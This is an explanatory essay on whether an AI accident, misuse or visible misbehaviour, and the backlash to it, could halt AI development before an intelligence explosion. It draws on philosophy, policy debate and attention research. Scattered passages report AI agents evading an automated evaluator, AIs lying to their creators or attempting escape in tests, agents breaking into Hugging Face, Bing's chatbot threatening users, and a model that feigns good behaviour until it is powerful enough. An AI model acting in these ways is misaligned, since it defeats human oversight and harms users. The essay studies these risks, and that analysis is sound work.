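# Could an AI disaster short of catastrophe, or the public backlash to it, halt AI development?

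## What does it mean to say that a disaster could stop AI development?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect one, while others think the idea rests on a mistake about how technologies grow. A different objection accepts that AI could improve AI but predicts that people will not let it. On this view, an AI system will first cause an accident, help a criminal, or behave in a way that alarms the public, and the reaction will bring restrictions strong enough to halt AI development. The disaster is sub-catastrophic, meaning that society, government and the AI industry can still function and respond afterward.

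### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Several later quotations leave out this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. Good did not advocate delay, because he thought that human survival depended on building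 the machine early.

The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In paraphrase, his premises are:

1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
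2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before long, unless defeaters prevent it. The time limits are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Computer programs are almost always extendible, and so are learning algorithms.

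Good's loop supplies the third premise, and it works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If it fails and, for example, each generation's improvement is half the previous one, starting from 10 per cent, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent and there is no explosion.

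Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models the loop with a common growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the capability of AI systems, k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds further progress. When r equals 1, capability grows exponentially. When r is greater than 1, capability approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that growth of this kind requires the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, to shrink towards zero, and he expects any real process to depart from the curve before that date. Full self-improvement would involve no humans, but partial self-improvement, in which AI systems do some of the research that produces their successors, has already begun. Ord cites the use of AI to help write the code for new AI systems.

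Many sceptics dispute the growth assumption. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources run short. One of his examples is drug research, where the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Someone who predicts that a disaster will stop AI development can reject all of these arguments. They may think AI systems could improve themselves without meeting any such limit, but expect a disaster to stop development before that happens.

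### Where a disaster enters the argument

That prediction falls under the qualification "absent defeaters" in Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents an explosion, the argument would establish only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

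Chalmers assumes that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough and face reasonably favourable circumstances. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and limits on resources like energy. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will or a contrary will, such as disinclination or active prevention, perhaps by "legal, financial, and military means". Counting a ban as motivational makes sense if one thinks of humanity as a whole, which could build the machine but decides against it. To a laboratory that wants to carry on, however, a ban is an outside circumstance, much like a power cut.

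The disasters Chalmers has in mind are a global war and a "gray goo" accident, in which self-copying nanomachines run out of control. Either might end all technological progress, including AI research. A sub-catastrophic disaster would leave the data centres running and the engineers' knowledge intact, so research would stop only if people chose to stop it. Such a disaster can therefore defeat the argument only by leading to active prevention, which is a motivational defeater rather than a situational one.

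The reasons for building AI would also remain after a disaster. Chalmers reports discussing with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the creation of AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created AI+ first. This was a single conversation about a government acting before any disaster, so it doesn't show how officials would reason after one. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters.

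*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors mostly work at Google DeepMind, examines the transition from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it describes as more capable than large organisations of humans. It lists deliberate slowdown as one of seven potential bottlenecks. According to the paper, "large, visible accidents or credible near-miss events" could shift public preferences, liability rules and regulatory thresholds so far that major further steps in scaling become "politically, legally or commercially infeasible", even where they remain technically and economically achievable.

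This is a claim about what could happen, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether any of their bottlenecks would halt progress for years or only slow it. They support the claim with opinion research, theories of accidents and existing legal thresholds, but do not work through a past case in which an accident halted a technology. They also describe pressures against a halt. Economic and military competition favours states that adopt powerful technologies over states that refuse them, and development can move to countries with weaker oversight.

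The claim also concerns scaling, which means building and running AI with more and more computing power. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling and recursive self-improvement as separate pathways to superintelligence that may run in parallel. A rule that blocks a larger training run would not by itself stop an AI system from searching for better algorithms on computers its developer already owns. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if their claim is true.

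### Accident, misuse and visible misbehaviour

Three kinds of event might set off the reaction, and they differ in whom the public is likely to blame.

An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault in an AI system or by careless reliance on it. For example, a hospital group's dosing software might give hundreds of patients the wrong amount of a drug. Misuse is harm that someone causes intentionally with the help of an AI system, for example if a criminal gang used a model to break into a water company's controls. Visible misbehaviour is conduct that an AI system's developers did not want and that outsiders learn about, whether or not it injures anyone.

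AI systems have already misbehaved on a scale that drew attention. Genewein and colleagues cite incidents documented in 2026 by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and METR, which evaluates them. Groups of AI agents had goals, large amounts of computing power and an automated evaluator. When the standard approaches failed, the agents coordinated on alternatives that the evaluator was not built to detect. Genewein and colleagues think these are unlikely to be isolated cases, because evaluating advanced AI takes a lot of software, with plenty of room for bugs and oversights.

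People could reasonably blame the imagined hospital accident on the hospital or the software firm, and the attack on the water company on the gang. Misbehaviour by an AI system implicates the technology more directly, although the developer can still blame it on a badly designed test.

### From an incident to a halt

Whatever the trigger, five things must happen before it stops an intelligence explosion.

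The disaster has to happen while humans still control the research. How long they will do so depends on takeoff speed, and estimates of that differ widely. Ord warns that self-improvement could also produce larger jumps in capability between model releases. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power, and the accidents that were supposed to provoke a response might never happen while a response was still possible.

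People then have to blame AI for what happened, and their anger has to spread from the particular product or company to the development of more capable AI. An event that has this effect is a warning shot, because it makes people much more worried about a larger future danger, but not every harmful event does this.

The anger also has to produce a binding restriction. Ord mentions several possible limits on self-improvement, including close monitoring, a cap on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches. Finally, the restriction has to cover self-improvement and remain in force. This is hard to achieve because a company can use its own models for its own research without releasing anything to the public, so a rule about products on the market could miss the activity entirely.

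The table gives each step an invented probability, on the assumption that all the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Invented probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens in time | 80% | 80% |
| People blame AI for it | 80% | 64% |
| They turn against AI development itself | 70% | 45% |
| A binding restriction follows | 70% | 31% |
| The restriction covers self-improvement and lasts | 60% | 19% |

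Each step in this example is more likely than not, but the whole sequence has less than a one in five chance of happening. The figures illustrate the structure of the claim and are not estimates of the real chances.

Multiplying the steps can also understate the chance of a halt, because there may be more than one disaster. With the same invented figures, a disaster that happens in time has about a 24 per cent chance of passing the remaining four steps. If there were three such disasters and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one led to a lasting halt would be about 55 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, since the same legislatures and companies would respond each time, and a public that was indifferent to the first disaster may be indifferent to the second. But people might also be readier to act after a second disaster because they remember the first.

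### Delay and prevention

Even if all five steps happen and AI systems stop improving AI, it matters whether the halt is permanent or a delay after which the work resumes.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI++ to arrive, so a moratorium of five or even twenty years would not undermine his argument. But a five-year halt starting today would refute a forecast that an explosion will take place before 2030. Delay can also be valuable in itself. One danger Ord sees in self-improvement is that capabilities would advance faster than safety research and society's ability to understand and respond, and a pause would give both some time to catch up.

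To defeat Chalmers's argument outright, prevention would have to last, and in 2010 he thought it "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". His later reply to commentators, which shares the main title *The Singularity*, discusses one commentator's proposal for an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would monitor and block all other attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers answered that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, and that a single breakaway project could get ahead of it. The same worry applies to a ban enforced by human officials, because a single project that escaped the ban could start an intelligence explosion.

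Historical evidence is more useful for judging whether a disaster could delay AI development than whether it could prevent it permanently. For an earlier technology, we can establish when a halt began, when it ended and which work continued in the meantime. We can't establish that a halt is permanent, because even one still in force could end later. But cases where people stopped a line of work after a disaster or an alarm and later resumed it suggest that such halts may not last.

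## Which AI incidents would turn people against AI development itself?

An AI incident could halt AI development only if people concluded from it that more capable AI would be dangerous too. After most accidents with a technology, people want a safer version of it. After a fatal car crash, for example, they may demand a recall or a lower speed limit, but hardly anyone asks engineers to stop designing cars.

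Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Not every focusing event is a warning shot about AI development. A wave of AI-assisted fraud, for example, could lead parliaments to hold hearings but leave their members thinking only about fraud. The essayist Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a comment that a reader reproduced under Elmore's *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025). People can disagree about whether the same incident was a narrow escape or a minor bug that the company has already patched.

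### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In August 2026, researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development set out eight conditions an event would have to meet to produce an effective response.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen, given what people now know about AI |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
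| Sudden | The harm comes quickly enough for people to experience it as one moment |
| Unexpected | It lies well outside what people had thought plausible |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that progress in AI contributed to it |
| Backlash | People become hostile to further AI development, not keener on it |
| Response available | A worked-out policy exists, and well-placed people are arguing for it |

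Attribution depends on what people believe, so a false rumour about AI could satisfy this condition, but a real AI disaster could not if its cause stayed hidden. Some of the conditions also conflict. An event that experts have predicted for years is probably likely to happen, but it may no longer surprise anyone.

### A pandemic started with the help of AI

The researchers consider it plausible that someone could use an AI system to design a pathogen and release it, because leading AI systems have already increased the number of people who could do such work. Companies' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and modify. An outbreak would be sudden, frightening and, to most people, unexpected. For comparison, COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths.

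Timing is less certain, because a government dealing with a severe pandemic would have little attention to spare for AI policy, while AI companies might carry on almost as before. Responding to the disaster could then take up the time in which governments might have acted on AI.

Attribution is a bigger problem. Investigators would first have to establish that the disease came from a laboratory, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. They would then have to show that AI made a real difference, and the pathogen itself might carry no sign of it. An AI company's records could help if the attacker had used a model on the company's servers. But companies may keep only the conversations their software flags as dangerous, and software that failed to block the attacker might not have flagged the conversation either. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful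 attacker could spread the questions over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models altogether.

Even a clear attribution might not produce a backlash. Scientists would probably be using AI to develop treatments, and governments would want more of it to watch for the next outbreak. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine the industry's answer in *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the attacker had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies could say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

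Yudkowsky and Soares also point to what happened after COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious in the laboratory. In August 2025 this research was still continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Few scientists do the dangerous kind, so a ban would have disrupted little work, and the possibility of a laboratory leak might have seemed reason enough for one. The precedent is discouraging, but it is weak evidence of how people respond to a disaster with a known cause, because the cause of COVID-19 remained in dispute.

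If police foiled an attack by arresting someone with a half-finished pathogen and a record of the AI conversations behind it, few people would doubt that AI had helped. However, nobody would have fallen ill, so the event would be far less visceral than a successful attack.

### A cyberattack on infrastructure

By contrast, people could probably trace an attack on a power grid or a water system to AI, but they would have a ready reason to want more AI.

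Cyberattacks disrupted critical infrastructure before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 a criminal group locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down and paid a $4.4 million ransom. AI has since made attacks easier. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation in which its own coding agent had carried out most of the steps autonomously, and attackers used coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first, so a successful large attack is plausible but not assured, and it could happen soon enough to affect AI development.

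How viscerally people would react to an AI incident depends on how much it disrupts daily life. The Ukrainian attack was technically more sophisticated than the one on Colonial Pipeline, but it left little impression outside the security profession. The pipeline shutdown caused queues at petrol stations, panic buying and higher prices, and the White House got involved, even though the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls.

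These attacks would have a harder time surprising people, because experts have warned about them for years, films have depicted them, and a gradual rise in their number would give people time to get used to them. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but by August investigators had not confirmed that AI played any role. An attack would have to be unusually harmful, or the AI unusually capable, to change many minds.

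A cyberattack would be easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic would. AI agents can leave recognisable traces, such as code changes made faster than any person could make them, and the model's developer may detect the operation, as Anthropic did in 2025.

The backlash could then turn into demand for AI-based defence. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing models that criminals could misuse in this way, and answered that the same abilities make its models crucial for defence. However, people might stop believing that defence could keep up if attacks kept interrupting electricity and water despite AI-based defences. But if a hostile state were behind the attacks, the public would probably direct its anger at that state, and the state's possession of powerful AI would become a reason to build more. The most readily available policies would also be security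 policies, such as faster repairs and early access to new models for defenders, which would not restrict AI research.

### How a disaster can misfire

A disaster won't turn people against AI development itself if they blame only the user or the company involved. There is some evidence that people also blame the AI system when it acts on its own initiative. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. OpenAI's agents behaved somewhat similarly when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. But the user in the story had asked for something harmless, and the story involved only the user and the AI, so the result doesn't show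 how people would judge a user who intended a crime, or how they would divide blame between an AI system and the company that built it.

The blame also has to spread from one system to AI in general. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two preregistered experiments that tested for this. Participants read about the conduct of a single AI or human assistant at work, and the researchers then measured their attitudes to AIs or humans as a group. The paper's subtitle, *Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One*, gives the main finding. This makes it more plausible that one bad incident could damage every AI company's reputation. But people can think worse of AI systems without wanting AI development to stop.

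Small incidents can also accustom people to larger ones. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people argued around 2010 that if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape, the world would surely take notice. Researchers have since recorded AIs doing both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The behaviour was rare and the tests were artificial, so each case was easy to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to treat a slightly more competent escape attempt as old news.

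Gwern describes the same process in industrial accidents, where investigators often find a long series of earlier faults that staff had taken as evidence the plant was safe, because nothing terrible had followed. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and people turned the threats into jokes and songs because the chatbot could not carry them out. These examples make it plausible that people get used to harmless misbehaviour, but they don't show that people would stay calm after an AI system had killed someone.

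A frightening event can increase investment. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans were alarmed and feared falling behind. In 1958 the United States created NASA and a new agency for advanced military research, and put federal money into science education. An AI incident could have the same effect if it seemed to show that a rival had better AI. Military robots are a likely case. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing its forces' casualties by up to 30 per cent, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers may want its own army to buy robots.

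### Gradual stigma or a single shock

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that AI could provoke a backlash without any single great disaster. He expects anger to build from many sources, including lost jobs, AI-generated pornography of real people, and deaths caused by hacked cars or drones. Decades of science fiction have already made people fear AI, so an incident only has to connect that fear with a real product.

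Miller thinks the result would be a moral stigma that made working on AI seem shameful. Researchers would move to other well-paid computing jobs, and investors would sell their shares to avoid being associated with the industry. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing and legal services would refuse to serve it. New laws would become easier to pass, as he says happened with bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning in the 1990s. He thinks the stigma could slow AI more than even severe regulation, because millions of people would act on it.

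Unlike legislation, a stigma of this kind would not require anyone to define which research to forbid. But it would work partly by driving away human researchers, and companies need fewer of them as AI systems do more of the research. A stigma that developed late would therefore have less effect on AI self-improvement. It would also have to take hold in every country with a capable AI industry. Miller accepts that global regulation is probably impossible without global stigma.

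Yudkowsky and Soares are more doubtful that a disaster would turn people against AI development. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that leaves survivors to learn from it must come from a much weaker system. People can then explain it away as a problem with weak systems. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft. Developers cannot trace an AI system's misbehaviour in this way, and they instead retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. The problem may then look solved to the public, which makes the disaster easier to explain away.

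This argument is about whether people would learn to fear superintelligence, but a halt might not require that fear. A legislature could ban the training of larger models in response to an AI disaster at a water company, even if none of its members had thought about superintelligence, and the ban could still obstruct an intelligence explosion. However, legislators worried about water companies will tend to write rules for those companies rather than restrict AI training.

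Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor AI disaster could provoke a disproportionate response. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use an AI disaster in the same way, but they would have to be in office and ready before it happened.

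Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, extends this point from politicians to the public. She argues that an event works as a warning shot only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. Reports would come in one hospital at a time. One hospital would report a power cut, another a faulty software update, and relatives of a victim might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

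Elmore's warning shot was ChatGPT. She already had views about what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation, and when she saw one do it, she left her job and started campaigning. Her account is compatible with the condition that a warning shot must be unexpected if the event can surprise people who already know what it would mean.

How to prepare the public is a separate problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that talking to people directly about human extinction will not build an effective movement, despite the publicity such warnings have received. Elmore wants people to learn a general reason for caution that would apply to many kinds of accident. Some readers of her essay advised campaigners to have policy proposals and political contacts ready for the short periods when officials are paying attention. Another reader rejected her goal, arguing that accidents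 are useful mainly because engineers can learn from them to make the technology safer, as investigators do with plane crashes. If most people think like that reader, accidents will lead to repairs and AI development will continue.

### Could preventing accidents make a ban less likely?

If a disaster is the most likely route to a ban, successful safety work might remove the reason for a ban. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne raise this possibility in *AI Survival Stories*, which examines how humanity might survive advanced AI. One way is a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans research into AI systems powerful enough to threaten it.

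They see large obstacles to such a ban: people disagree about the danger, AI is profitable, and any country that stops alone will fall behind. A serious accident could persuade people that the danger is real. It could also help countries coordinate by making the capability that caused it an obvious thing to ban. But the accident would have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and not something a small correction could have prevented.

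Small accidents are more likely to happen than large ones but less likely to lead to a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small accident has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 2 per cent chance of then producing a ban, while a large one has a 5 per cent chance of happening and a 40 per cent chance of then producing a ban. The overall chance of a ban is 1 per cent from the small accident and 2 per cent from the large one. Even a great many deaths may not lead to a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most of the devices that pollute.

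Work to prevent accidents could therefore backfire. Fewer and milder accidents would leave the public complacent, a ban would become less likely, and companies would go on to build systems that could destroy humanity. So the three philosophers recommend using AI accidents to win support for a ban.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also expect the people who profit from AI to describe a fatal malfunction as a technical glitch, and they caution that an accident too large to dismiss might come too late. Their main worry is that there may be no warning, because a dangerous AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

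They propose relying on job losses instead. Rapid automation is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and it would bring in trade unions and small businesses that otherwise take little interest in AI safety. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could also strengthen authoritarian movements and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. They want campaigners to work hard for a ban once an accident has happened. They doubt that job losses would trigger a ban, because they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change policy in the United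 States or China.

Kate Vredenburgh agrees with them, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban than calm reflection is. Each new AI system adds only a little risk, so officials who assess systems one at a time may never find a reason to stop. But she thinks accidents are less useful against dangers that build up slowly, because society may absorb every shock until it is close to collapse. She also argues that a regulator who relaxes safety rules in the hope of an accident treats the victims merely as a means. That objection may not apply if the regulator relaxes the rules only to promote economic growth, but then whether an accident of the right size ever happens is a matter of luck.

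Preventing accidents may still reduce the chance of a ban, but Cappelen and colleagues clarify that this is no reason to let people come to harm, which removes most of the practical conflict. Campaigners also have a selfish reason to prevent accidents because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, it is difficult to exploit an accident convincingly if you did nothing to prevent it. A near miss could warn the public without any victims, if a company stops a dangerous system in time and publishes what happened. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think near misses might be enough to produce a ban, whereas Gwern expects people to take them as proof that the safeguards work.

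### What survey experiments have found

An experiment could test part of this dispute directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about either an AI accident or something unrelated, then ask whether they supported a pause in AI development. A search found no published experiment of this kind.

The closest evidence concerns misuse. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) compared respondents who were told about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns with respondents who were not. The informed group was significantly more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use, and a further study again found more support for halting AI development. This is evidence against the idea that people will blame misuse only on the user, since the deceivers were political campaigns and some respondents still turned against the technology.

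Even without this information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats in the comparison group supported a ban. But people can support a ban in a survey without caring enough to vote on it. Elmore believes that most people already agree with a pause but don't regard it as their most important issue. If she is right, an accident would matter more for making the issue urgent to people who already agree than for converting others.

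*Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that has questioned 11 randomly selected American adults from an online panel every day since April 18, 2024, so it can compare answers from before and after any important incident. Because the daily sample is small, comparing the four weeks before an incident with the four weeks after it would involve only about 308 people in each period. If opinion on a yes-or-no question were evenly divided, the difference between the two periods would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The survey would detect a sharp turn against AI, but could easily miss a shift of three or four points.

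## How long does public attention last after a disaster?

If a disaster turned the public against AI development, legislators would still have to draft a bill, hold hearings and vote, which usually takes months. By then, many of the people who had been angry might be thinking about something else.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely concentrates on a domestic problem for long, even an important one that nobody has solved. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

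1. Pre-problem stage: The problem exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public becomes interested.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public. People are also confident that society can solve the problem fairly quickly if it tries.
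3. Realising the cost: People gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from large groups, because many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Gradual decline: Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By now another problem is usually entering the second stage.
5. Post-problem stage: Interest returns only in occasional bursts, although on average the problem still gets more attention than it did before the cycle began.

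The cycle suggests why a demand to halt AI development might weaken, but it doesn't predict how much time a government would have, because the stages vary in length. In the first weeks after a disaster, a halt might look simple, since only a few companies would have to stop training models. People would then hear what they could lose, such as better medical software, the value of their pension funds, or a military advantage over a country that kept developing AI.

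Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. He wrote that those that do generally share three features: the problem hurts some minority much more than it hurts most people, the arrangements that cause the suffering greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting in itself or has stopped being exciting.

So far, AI has the first two features. A faulty AI system in a hospital injures some patients but leaves everyone else unharmed. Millions of people find AI useful, and powerful companies profit from it. Mass unemployment would create many more victims, though Downs included unemployment among the problems that directly affect only a minority. Human extinction would affect everyone, but it is a possible future harm, not a current one.

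The third feature fits less well, because AI keeps producing news. According to Columbia Journalism Review, online news sites began to cover ChatGPT heavily about two months after its release in November 2022. Coverage peaked on February 7 and 8, 2023, according to The Decoder, around the time Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot. The chatbot's threats to users became a major story about a week later, so the announcement seems to have drawn more coverage than the threats. New products could therefore keep AI in the news without keeping attention on its dangers.

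### How quickly attention falls

Researchers usually measure attention by counting page views, searches or posts, and often express its decline as a half-life, the time it takes to fall by half. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) fitted two rates of decline to Twitter posts about hurricanes. The faster decline had an average half-life of 1.3 days, and the slower one had a median half-life of about 24 days. The second figure is rough because some storms came back into the news, in one case through a political fight over recovery money long after the storm.

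A deadlier disaster won't necessarily hold attention longer. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) tracked readership of Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes and found that how quickly readers lost interest did not depend on the number of deaths. However, among the crashes with the greatest impact, those that attracted more readers at first also kept more of them in the long run.

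The decline in public attention slows with time. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) examined daily views of English Wikipedia articles about five kinds of event. Views fell exponentially until 10 or 11 days after the peak, and more slowly after that. They rose again after about a year, possibly because people remembered the anniversary.

There is also evidence that public attention has become shorter. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter each hour, using a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, a drop of about a third. Hashtags peaked at about the same level as before, but they rose and fell faster. The researchers found similar changes in Google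 searches, Reddit comments, film ticket sales over four decades and phrases in books over a century.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention. People imitate one another in taking up a new topic, grow bored as material about it accumulates, and move on to something newer. This cycle speeds up when people produce and consume material faster. But the researchers found almost no acceleration in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, so the result may not apply to people who follow a subject closely, such as the staff of a legislative committee.

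None of these indicators measures how much people still care. Someone who has read about a plane crash has little reason to look it up again, but may still want safer aircraft years later. *The Countryside in 1980* (Clifford and Lowe, 1980) reports that alarm about the environment in Britain had diminished by the end of the 1970s, but support for the environmental movement remained strong.

A search found no published study of how news coverage or search volume declines after an AI incident, and public incident databases can't easily fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, built largely by volunteers, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the number of reports on an incident does not measure public interest in it. One contributor described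 ending the search for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

The dates of the reports are also a poor guide to how long attention lasts, because, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, journalists often return to an incident months or years later in analyses and articles about trends. Search data might work better. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* found that searches for ChatGPT followed almost the same curve as worldwide news coverage of it, though the interest was in a product launch, not an accident.

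### How much attention would remain at the vote?

Suppose attention halves every *h* weeks. After *t* weeks, the fraction remaining is 2^(−t/h). The table applies this formula to four invented half-lives.

| Half-life | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.1% | 0.01% | Practically none |
| 8 weeks | 11% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 13 weeks | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
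| 26 weeks | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

Even the shortest of these half-lives is longer than the 24 days that *Hurricanes and hashtags* found for the slower part of the decline. With a 24-day half-life, about half a per cent of the original attention would remain after six months. For a tenth to remain after two years, the half-life would have to be about 31 weeks.

Assuming a constant half-life overstates the later losses of attention, because the decline slows after the first days. Suppose instead that from the tenth day attention fell in inverse proportion to the time since the disaster. About 5.5 per cent of the tenth-day level would remain after six months, 2.7 per cent after a year and 1.4 per cent after two years. Most of the loss would happen in the first few months, so a legislature that had already taken a year to respond would lose comparatively little public attention by taking another.

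Legislatures sometimes act on a disaster after most public attention has probably faded. The US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, about 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Acting that late requires someone to keep working on the issue after most people have stopped following it.

### Organised advocates and the chance to act

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that harms, or could harm, a particular place or group. The public must also learn of it at almost the same time as officials do, which gives officials and companies little chance to prepare their account of the event or keep it quiet.

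Birkland measured changes in the political agenda mainly by how much testimony witnesses gave at congressional hearings and what they talked about. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise and try to widen or contain the debate.

The differences between types of disaster depend partly on which groups are already organised. After an earthquake, no interest group defends the cause of the harm, and seismologists and engineers have proposals for safer buildings ready. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts pressing for prevention, so discussion tended to concentrate on relief. An oil spill brings environmental groups into conflict with the oil industry, but pictures of blackened beaches and dead birds make the harm hard to deny.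 The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused little visible damage, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each claim that it had proved them right.

An AI incident could resemble any of these. A model that shut down a city's water supply would do visible harm, as an oil spill does. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and engineers stopped it before it hurt anyone, the argument would probably be more like the one over nuclear power.

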